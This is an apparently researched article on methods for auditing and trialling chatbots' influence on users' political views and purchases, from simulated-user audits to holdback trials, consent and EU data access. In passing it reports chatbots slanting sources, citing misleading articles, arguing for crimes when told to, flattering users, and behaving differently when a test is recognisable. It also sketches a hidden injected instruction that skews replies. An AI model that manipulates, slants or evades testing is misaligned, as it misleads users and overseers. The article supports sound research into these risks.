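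The interval covers only chance variation in the replies to this script, and a differently worded request might produce a different gap. If the researchers compare 20 products this way, they should expect about one statistically significant difference even if the chatbot treats both profiles identically.

### Voting advice

Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with established online voting guides. The test used 1,500 fictitious voter profiles with ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok, according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). The authority's press release, *AP warns* (2025), reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases. One chatbot did so in over 80%.

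Those percentages alone don't prove bias, since they depend on which voters the researchers invented. The University of Amsterdam (2025) reports that some parties hardly ever came up even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly, which is stronger evidence of bias. The authority said that nobody had deliberately biased the chatbots, according to The Jakarta Post (2025).

A voter would struggle to notice this error. GroenLinks-PvdA is a plausible match for someone on the left, and that voter can't see that people with quite different left-wing views are getting the same answer.

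Another election audit is harder to interpret. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", and nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure combines three faults, so it doesn't show how many answers were slanted.

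Chatbots also recommended candidates before Brazil's 2026 elections in a study by the campaign group Ekō. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026) describes the study in an AI-generated summary. ChatGPT was one of the chatbots that recommended candidates, although it almost never picked one when Princeton researchers tested it before the US midterms. An audit in one country may therefore be a poor guide to how chatbots behave in another.

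*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (2025) queried models every day from July to November 2024. Fortune (2025) reports that the study collected 16 million responses and that statements such as "I am a Democrat" tended to sway the answers. The models' descriptions of the candidates also shifted over time, but the researchers caution that this could have several causes. A campaign produces new events every day, and these could change a chatbot's answers even if the chatbot itself stayed the same.

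### When the chatbot remembers the user

Hagar's experiment avoided that problem by fixing everything except the memory. Six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterms. For each question, a simulated search engine returned the same ten articles, with equal numbers from left-leaning, center and right-leaning publishers, plus one article that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. Each model answered every question with no memory of the user and with each of nine short memories. Hagar ran every combination ten times, for 3,000 trials.

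| What the model remembered | Change in the sources it cited |
|---|---|
| The user likes a certain publisher | The publisher was among the first three sources in 33 to 39 more answers per 100 |
| The user is a Republican | Shifted right, as if one left-leaning source became a right-leaning one in every five answers |
| The user is a Democrat | No clear shift compared with no memory |
| The user is a professor, or a real estate broker | No clear shift |
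| The user distrusts mainstream media and has a theory about the integrity of the election | Shifted right by about as much as for a Republican, and cited the misleading article in 6 more answers per 100 |

The last result varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 cited the misleading article in 24% of answers without the memory and 54% with it, while OpenAI's models never cited one. Citing an article doesn't mean endorsing it. Without any memory, all six models favored left-leaning publishers in their first three citations, although the search results were balanced.

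People may want a chatbot to draw on publishers they like. But someone who mentioned a political view months ago may not realize that the remark still affects which sources they see, and would have to compare answers with another user to find out.

Hagar used open-source software to run the models because companies don't fully disclose how their commercial chatbots' memory works. The results show how these models respond to a memory, but ChatGPT and Claude may store or use memories differently.

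### Product recommendations

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) audited the versions that consumers use. The researchers asked 117 shopping questions that people had typed into chatbots, each three times, on the ChatGPT and Gemini websites and in Google Search. They also sent the questions to the ChatGPT and Gemini APIs, which software developers use to access the models. This produced 1,536 responses.

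When ChatGPT recommended a product, it expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", 79% of the time. Gemini did so 7% of the time and Google's AI Overviews 2%. The audit didn't test whether anyone had paid for the recommendations, but it shows that AI systems can present similar advice as a list of options or as something like a friend's opinion.

The answers were also unstable. When ChatGPT answered the same question twice, on average only 18% of the products it named appeared in both answers. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. A screenshot of a chatbot praising one phone is therefore very weak evidence that the chatbot is promoting that phone.

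The chatbots' websites and APIs also drew on largely different sources. When asked the same question moments apart, ChatGPT's website and API had on average 12% of their source websites in common, and Gemini's had about 15%. Some of this gap may come from differences between the models, since ChatGPT's website didn't reveal which model it was using. Whatever its cause, the gap weakens audits that rely on APIs, including the daily study of the 2024 election. Its researchers used APIs partly because chatbot websites limited how many questions they could ask.

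The way simulated users phrase a request can also hide a chatbot's bias toward sponsored products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier tests of sponsored recommendations on twelve models. Adding a short instruction to the user's message removed the bias on every model, except with harmful products. If an auditor's simulated shoppers all ask for neat comparisons, the audit could clear a chatbot that steers people who ask more casually.

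### Whether a model will try to persuade

Developers can also test a model before release by telling it to persuade someone and counting how often it tries. Kowal and colleagues built such a test with 600 topics, from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and serious crimes. GPT-4o played the person being persuaded. The researchers counted attempts whether or not they worked, so no human had to read arguments for joining a terrorist group.

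Many models that refused to help with a crime still argued that someone else should commit it. On 100 clearly harmful topics, GPT-4o refused every request for direct help but tried to persuade in 59 cases.

Results change quickly between model versions. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade users on fewer than 10% of the clearly harmful topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried on almost all of them, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. A higher reasoning setting cut Gemini 3 Pro's rate from about 90% to about 25%, but made no difference for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose rates were already near zero.

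These tests measure whether a model obeys an explicit instruction to persuade people on extreme subjects. A model could refuse every such instruction and still agree to promote a fund or a tax policy, and most operators with a hidden aim would ask for something milder like this. The public version of the test, Inspect Evals' *APE*, includes a condition without the instruction to persuade, which could help researchers count unrequested persuasion attempts.

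### What simulated users miss

Language models that play users may be more patient, articulate or agreeable than people. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that researchers widely dispute whether models can stand in for human psychology. These differences matter less when an audit scores only the chatbot's first reply. In a long conversation, each reply depends on what the user said before, so an unrealistic simulated user can take the conversation in a direction that few people would.

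Audits that use new accounts also miss anything a system does only after it has collected enough information about a user. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), simulated users watched many partisan videos, but this didn't make TikTok's recommendations clearly political. The researchers had to train the accounts more actively, then check that the training had worked. Auditing a chatbot that builds up a memory over months would need similarly long preparation, and an audit with new accounts could find nothing because it ended too soon.

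A system might also recognize the test. Hundreds of new accounts asking the same question are easy to spot, and a company with something to hide could give them neutral answers. The wording of a test can also reveal it. Kowal and colleagues' instructions said that the conversation was part of a research study. When they removed that sentence and another that urged the model to try hard, Gemini 3 Pro's attempts on harmful topics fell to 75%. Because they removed both at once, the result doesn't show which sentence mattered.

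Terms of service may forbid automated accounts. Sandvig and colleagues warned in 2014 that some scholarly associations told researchers never to break a site's terms, which could make an audit impossible to publish. European researchers may now have another way to study chatbots. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026. The designation brings obligations on independent audits and researchers' access to data.

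### From slanted answers to changed minds

To estimate how much influence a slant has, researchers can multiply the slant they find in an audit by an effect from an experiment with people. In the credit card example, the chatbot recommended the card to 8% more of the users with money worries. In the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, telling a chatbot to persuade raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points. If a recommendation had the same effect on the choice of a credit card, the extra recommendations would raise the share of these users who choose the card by

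0.08 × 34 ≈ 2.7 percentage points.

Both numbers are uncertain. The audit's interval runs from 2 to 14 points, and people probably choose a credit card more carefully than an ebook. If a recommendation raised take-up by only 5 points, the low estimate would be 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points. With the full ebook effect, the high estimate would be 0.14 × 34 ≈ 4.8 points, almost fifty times as much.

Auditing for political slant is harder still, because a more slanted answer isn't always more persuasive. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter and colleagues, 2024), an early study that measured both slant and persuasion, was conducted during the 2024 US presidential campaign. It found that language models leaned left, and that talking to them influenced voters even though nobody had told the models to persuade. Biden supporters and neutral voters tended to move further toward Biden when the answers favored him more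 strongly. Among Trump supporters, a fall in support for Trump was associated with answers that favored Biden subtly rather than strongly. An audit that multiplied one slant score by one average effect would miss this difference.

An overall slant score can also mislead. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* compared 43 models with US politicians, judges and voters. The models looked moderate overall only because strongly partisan positions on different topics canceled out. An audit that averaged over topics could therefore find little slant in a chatbot that leans strongly one way on abortion and just as strongly the other way on taxes.

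According to the paper's abstract, people moved an average of 3.5 percentage points toward the measured position of the model they talked to. But in the experiment, models that simply discussed an issue had no detectable effect in that direction. The average shift from a chatbot that nobody has told to argue could therefore be 3.5 points or close to zero.

An estimate for a whole electorate also has to account for how many people ask. A September 2026 survey that Hagar cites found that 11% of registered US voters used chatbots for election information. (The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives 13% for eligible UK voters in the week before the 2024 election.) Even with the larger effect, the average shift across all US voters would be

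0.11 × 3.5 ≈ 0.4 percentage points.

Researchers shouldn't make this adjustment to an effect like the one in Kalla's eight-week trial. The trial's average effect already includes people who never raised the subject, so the adjustment would count them twice.

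## Randomized trials in chatbots people already use

Researchers can measure a chatbot's influence directly by randomly varying how it behaves toward people who use it in ordinary life. Some users get a version with the suspected slant, and others get one without it. Weeks later, the researchers survey both groups outside the chat. The difference between the groups' average opinions is the effect of the slant. Multiplying an audit's result by an effect from another experiment gives only a rough guess at this influence.

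A randomized trial can detect persuasion even if no user notices it. Someone whose view of rent control has shifted may believe it never changed, but the survey measures only their current view. News and elections affect both groups alike, so they can't explain a difference between the groups. Asking about many subjects without mentioning the chatbot helps keep people from guessing which one is being studied.

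During the 2024 US election campaign, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues randomly varied how often people on X saw posts in their feeds expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic rules (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a parallel experiment, people who saw more of them felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06), but the effects are in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused the change.

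Afterwards, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed no impact on their experience of X. Others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. A complaint form would not have revealed the effect, but comparing the groups did.

### Holdback trials by the developer

A chatbot's developer can run the most realistic trial, a holdback trial. The developer withholds a feature, such as ads, memory or a new system prompt, from a random group of users, while everyone else gets it as usual.

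Facebook has done this with advertising for years, by keeping a random 0.5% of its users on a version with few or no ads. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) compared these users with users who see ads, to test whether ads make the site less valuable to people. Across the 53,166 users recruited, the typical person would need about $32 a month to give up Facebook, with no significant difference between the two groups.

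A developer could study opinions the same way. Once it has randomly assigned users to two groups, researchers can survey samples from both whenever they have a new question. The trial costs the company little beyond the survey, but outsiders depend on the company to choose a feature worth testing and to publish the result even if it is unwelcome.

A holdback trial can also test only what the company can switch off. The company can easily remove a system prompt, but if a model's slant comes from training, the company would need a second model without that slant for comparison. If users repeat the chatbot's arguments to friends in the holdback group, the measured difference between the groups will be smaller than the true effect.

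Companies already run A/B tests, but these often don't measure persuasion. The test described in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) randomly assigned a version of a software agent to each new conversation and collected ratings from 1 to 5. This can show which version people like, but it can't detect a gradual change of opinion, because the same person may use one version on Monday and the other on Tuesday. A persuasion trial has to randomly assign each person to one version and keep them on it throughout.

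OpenAI's A/B test of its flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025 was close to such a trial. If the company had kept the groups separate for longer and surveyed them outside the chat, it could have learned whether the flattery changed what people believed.

### Chatbots that researchers run

Researchers can also build their own chatbot on a commercial model and offer it for everyday use. They write each version's system prompt, so they know exactly how the versions differ. Kalla ran his eight-week stealth trial this way.

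Researchers who build their own chatbot have to pay for the model and make something that people will keep using. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), a small study with a purpose-built chatbot, 50 people enrolled, but two withdrew and two never used it. Some requests timed out, often complicated coding or technical ones. People who need help with those may go back to ChatGPT and ask their other questions there too.

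People may also avoid asking a researcher's chatbot about private matters. That study let participants delete any exchange they didn't want the researchers to use, and only six people did, removing 14 queries. The rest may have had little to hide, but if they asked their private questions elsewhere, the trial would miss the conversations in which people most want advice.

Telling people to use a chatbot solves the problem of low use but makes the use less natural. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Because all of them used it, the study could compare ways of using ChatGPT but could not measure the effect of using it at all. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did compare use with non-use. It assigned some people to the companion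 chatbot Replika and others to a task without AI, and checked daily that they complied.

### Browser extensions that alter a live service

Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension, a small program that people add to their web browser, to reorder participants' X feeds without the company's help. Each time a participant opened the feed, the extension intercepted the posts from X's servers and sent them to the researchers' computers. A language model scored the political posts for hostility, and the extension then displayed the reordered feed. The first load took about three seconds longer than usual, in the control groups too.

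A similar extension could intercept a chatbot's reply and have another model rewrite it. This would be harder than reordering a feed, because each reply in a conversation depends on earlier ones. The chatbot's record would still contain the original reply, so it might lack the context to answer a question about something that appeared only in the rewritten one. The extension could instead add a hidden instruction to the user's message before it leaves the browser. The chatbot would then write the slanted reply itself, but the user might find the instruction by opening the same conversation on a phone.

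*GPTFootprint* (2025) ran an extension on the live ChatGPT site for seven days, but the extension only added a side panel about the environmental impact of the user's queries. Participants had to install it from a ZIP file and use ChatGPT only in Chrome. Restrictions like these exclude people who mostly use a phone. In the feed experiment on X, 1,256 of the 5,626 people who began screening finished the experiment (22%). Many dropped out at the start because their device or browser was unsupported.

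Extensions can also remove a slant. In the experiment that reduced hostile posts, participants saw 91.2% fewer of them than the control group. An extension that stripped promotional language from a shopping chatbot's replies would let outsiders run something close to a holdback trial without exposing anyone to extra persuasion.

### Paying people to use a service

In an encouragement design, researchers change who uses a chatbot rather than the chatbot itself. They offer a randomly chosen group an incentive to use it, such as a payment, and later survey everyone in the study. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) used paid quizzes to encourage people to follow content during the 2024 US elections. It cites other studies in which researchers paid people to watch CNN instead of Fox News, or paid people in China to read foreign news.

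Some people will use the chatbot without encouragement, and others will ignore the encouragement. The researchers therefore divide the difference in opinion between the groups by the difference in how many people used the service:

effect of use = difference in outcome ÷ difference in uptake.

Suppose 70% of the encouraged group uses the chatbot, compared with 40% of the other group, and their average opinions differ by 0.01 SD. Then

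0.01 ÷ (0.70 − 0.40) ≈ 0.033 SD.

The division works because the encouragement changed the behavior of only 30 in every 100 people, so those 30 must account for the whole difference. This assumes that the payment affects opinions only by getting people to use the chatbot, and doesn't discourage anyone from using it.

The result applies to people who use the chatbot because of the encouragement, not to enthusiasts who would have used it anyway and may be the people it influences most. The result also reflects the overall effect of using the chatbot, including the effect of any accurate information it provides. To isolate the effect of a slant, researchers could encourage one group to use a slanted chatbot and another to use a more neutral one, though the two chatbots would probably differ in other ways too.

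| Design | What differs between the groups | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's holdback trial | The version of the live service | Getting the company's cooperation | The company controls what to test and publish |
| Researchers' own chatbot | The hidden instructions | Building it and paying for the model | People may take important questions elsewhere |
| Browser extension | The text on the user's screen | Software and recruitment | It misses phone users, and altered replies can confuse the chatbot |
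| Encouragement | How many people use the service | Payments to a very large sample | It can't separate the slant from the chatbot's other effects |

### When a model changes overnight

When a company replaces its chatbot's model for everyone at once, researchers can treat the change as a natural experiment, in which an outside event partly substitutes for random assignment.

*Large Language Lovers* (2026) used this method on r/MyBoyfriendisAI, a Reddit forum about AI companions. It tracked the forum's mood and topics each day before and after OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and tested separately for an immediate jump and a change in the trend. If a chatbot changed opinions gradually, the change in the trend would probably matter more.

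Other events around the same date could have produced the same pattern, and there was no control group to rule them out. The forum's members were probably also discussing the update itself, so a change in their mood might reflect their opinion of GPT-5 rather than anything it told them. Regular opinion surveys of people who use different chatbots would give better evidence.

Researchers also have to know what changed in the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-5 in the ChatGPT interface was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and pushed back more. But when the researchers tested GPT-5 through the API in October, its behavior was the reverse of what an earlier benchmark had recorded in August. If a model can change that much without a new name, a study that relies on announced release dates may misjudge when its users' experience changed. (Differences between the two tests might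 explain some of the reversal.)

A gradual release can be better for research than a sudden one. If the company chooses at random who gets the new model first, everyone still waiting is a control group. The comparison ends when they get it too, so the survey has to come before then.

### How many people a trial needs

The number of people a trial needs depends mostly on how small an effect it should be able to find. With two equal groups, the usual formula is

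*n* per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²,

where *d* is the effect in SD units. The 1.96 sets the usual standard for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of meeting that standard if the effect is real. Because *d* is squared, an effect a tenth as large needs a hundred times as many people.

Researchers need fewer people if they also ask for opinions beforehand, because they can then subtract the part of each final answer that the first one predicts. This multiplies the required number of people by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the two answers. With a correlation of 0.8, the trial needs 36% as many people.

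| Effect to detect | People per group | With prior opinion (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD, as in Kalla's overt conversation | 121 | 44 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 560 |
| 0.034 SD, as in Kalla's stealth trial | 13,600 | 4,900 |
| 0.01 SD, as in the encouragement example | 157,000 | 56,000 |

With roughly 1,053 people per group, Kalla's trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 SD, or about 0.07 SD after adjusting for prior opinions at that correlation. The trial was big enough to find a moderate effect, but finding one as small as his estimate would take several times as many people.

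Researchers can reduce these numbers by recording when the relevant subject first comes up. Until then the slanted and neutral chatbots behave identically, so the slant can't affect who raises the subject, and researchers can fairly compare only the users in each group who raised it. Suppose 10% of users raise it and the chatbot moves them by 0.34 SD. The trial then needs about 136 such users per group, or about 1,360 users per group in total instead of 13,600.

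The adjusted design needs about 9,800 people in total to detect an effect of 0.034 SD on the average user. Piccardi and colleagues paid $20.50 to each person who finished, including payment for the screening task. At that rate, payments alone would come to about $200,000. If the same share of people finished as in their study, researchers would have to screen about 44,000 people. An eight-week trial would cost more. A well-funded university team could barely afford one such trial, and could hardly run one for every subject and every chatbot.

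A company with 10 million users could get the 4,900 people it needs much more easily. If it held back 0.5% of its users, or 50,000 people, and one in ten answered surveys before and after, it would have 5,000. Independent researchers can therefore detect or rule out large and moderate effects, but it is developers who can routinely measure small effects on ordinary users.

### What participants can know in advance

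Large companies can also run experiments without asking anyone's permission. In January 2012, Facebook hid some positive or negative posts from the feeds of about 689,000 users for a week. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that people who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own. Facebook relied on users' acceptance of its general data policy instead of asking them to agree to the study. After a public outcry, the journal published a statement of concern about whether users had been able to give informed consent or opt out.

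The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations, and reliably detecting an effect that small takes around 39,000 people per group. Asking each of them for explicit consent would have slowed the study and perhaps made the sample less representative, but those drawbacks don't entitle a company to experiment on people's moods without it.

Jeffrey Hancock, one of the three researchers behind the Facebook study, later worked with Piccardi and colleagues on the X experiment. The researchers asked everyone for consent but gave them only essential information about the study's purpose. Participants chose to install the extension and could leave at any time without penalty. They knew they were in an experiment but not which posts it was moving.

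A chatbot trial could do much the same. Researchers could tell participants that they may receive an altered version of the chatbot, that the alteration may affect what information it emphasizes, and that they will find out the details at the end. The researchers would withhold which subject the alteration concerned, which way it leaned, and who received which version. They could also promise to avoid subjects such as health or personal finances, where bad advice could do lasting harm.

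Even a general statement of this kind might put people on guard. Orchinik and Rand's four-sentence warning reduced persuasion without saying in which direction people might be persuaded. If both groups read the same statement, the comparison between them is still fair, but it measures the effect on people who have some reason for suspicion. Unsuspecting users might be easier to persuade. Researchers could estimate the difference in a short laboratory experiment that randomly varies the consent form.

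### Telling people afterwards

According to AIhub, researchers in the large political persuasion studies in *Science* and *Nature* debriefed all participants (explained what the experiment did and why) and randomized the direction of persuasion so that the experiments wouldn't shift opinion overall. This balancing protects an election better than it protects the participants, because it doesn't restore anyone's earlier opinion.

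Telling people that an AI is biased may not stop it from changing their attitudes. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes a study in *Science Advances* in which 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with help from a biased AI. Telling them about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the change in their attitudes. Warnings did help in several experiments with persuasive chatbots, so the lack of effect here may be partly specific to AI writing help, where people may come to regard the arguments as their own.

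The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues were more successful because a second chatbot rebutted the claims each person had read. A long trial would need something similar, such as a summary of what the chatbot had argued, what it had left out and where to find opposing arguments. Researchers could then survey people again to check whether the effect was gone.

Researchers also have to debrief participants who leave early. About a quarter of those who qualified for the feed experiment on X didn't finish it. In a trial of a persuasive chatbot, a debriefing at the end of the final survey would miss dropouts who might already have received weeks of slanted answers. Researchers can ask for a separate contact address at the start and send the debriefing to everyone.

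Experiments on a forum, like the University of Zurich's, also affect people who haven't agreed to take part. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes an alternative, an extension that replaces posts and comments, including their author names, times and vote counts, on a participant's own screen without posting anything to Reddit. If participants reply to an invented comment, though, the researchers must keep that reply from appearing in the real discussion. A study that adds anything to the forum itself should have the moderators' permission.

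### Who can study the chatbots that people use

Developers have usage logs and can randomly assign their users to different versions of a chatbot, but none appears to have published a randomized trial of whether its live chatbot changes users' opinions. Google DeepMind's manipulation study used recruited participants instead of Gemini's ordinary users. Anthropic's study of Claude conversations used real users but had no random assignment. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* reports that most of the significant differences in the DeepMind results were between participants in India and those in the UK or the US. A developer could repeat the same live trial in each country, which few outside researchers could afford.

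The EU's Digital Services Act may make some of this information available. The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Act, so OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet additional obligations, including assessing and reducing risks to elections and fundamental rights. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced the same duties for Reddit, and these could help researchers look for covert AI accounts there.

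In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) describe two ways for researchers to get data. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request data to study these risks or whether the company's measures against them are adequate. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is already using this route to study Google's AI Overviews. Article 40(12) covers a wider group of researchers, including some at nonprofits, but only for data publicly accessible on the service. Most chatbot conversations are private, so the second route will probably reveal little about persuasion.

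It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT these rules cover. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it both answers prompts and searches the web, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. Vermeulen and Lemoine say the rules cover the search function. They see a case for treating ordinary chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission hasn't settled the question. Researchers might therefore be unable to examine conversations in which someone asks for advice without triggering a web search.

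These two routes give researchers access to data, but neither lets them decide which users get which version of ChatGPT. Researchers could ask for the results of trials that OpenAI has already run, which might reveal a great deal if the company had surveyed people's opinions. If it had recorded only ratings and usage, they would learn which version people liked, but not whether it changed their opinions.
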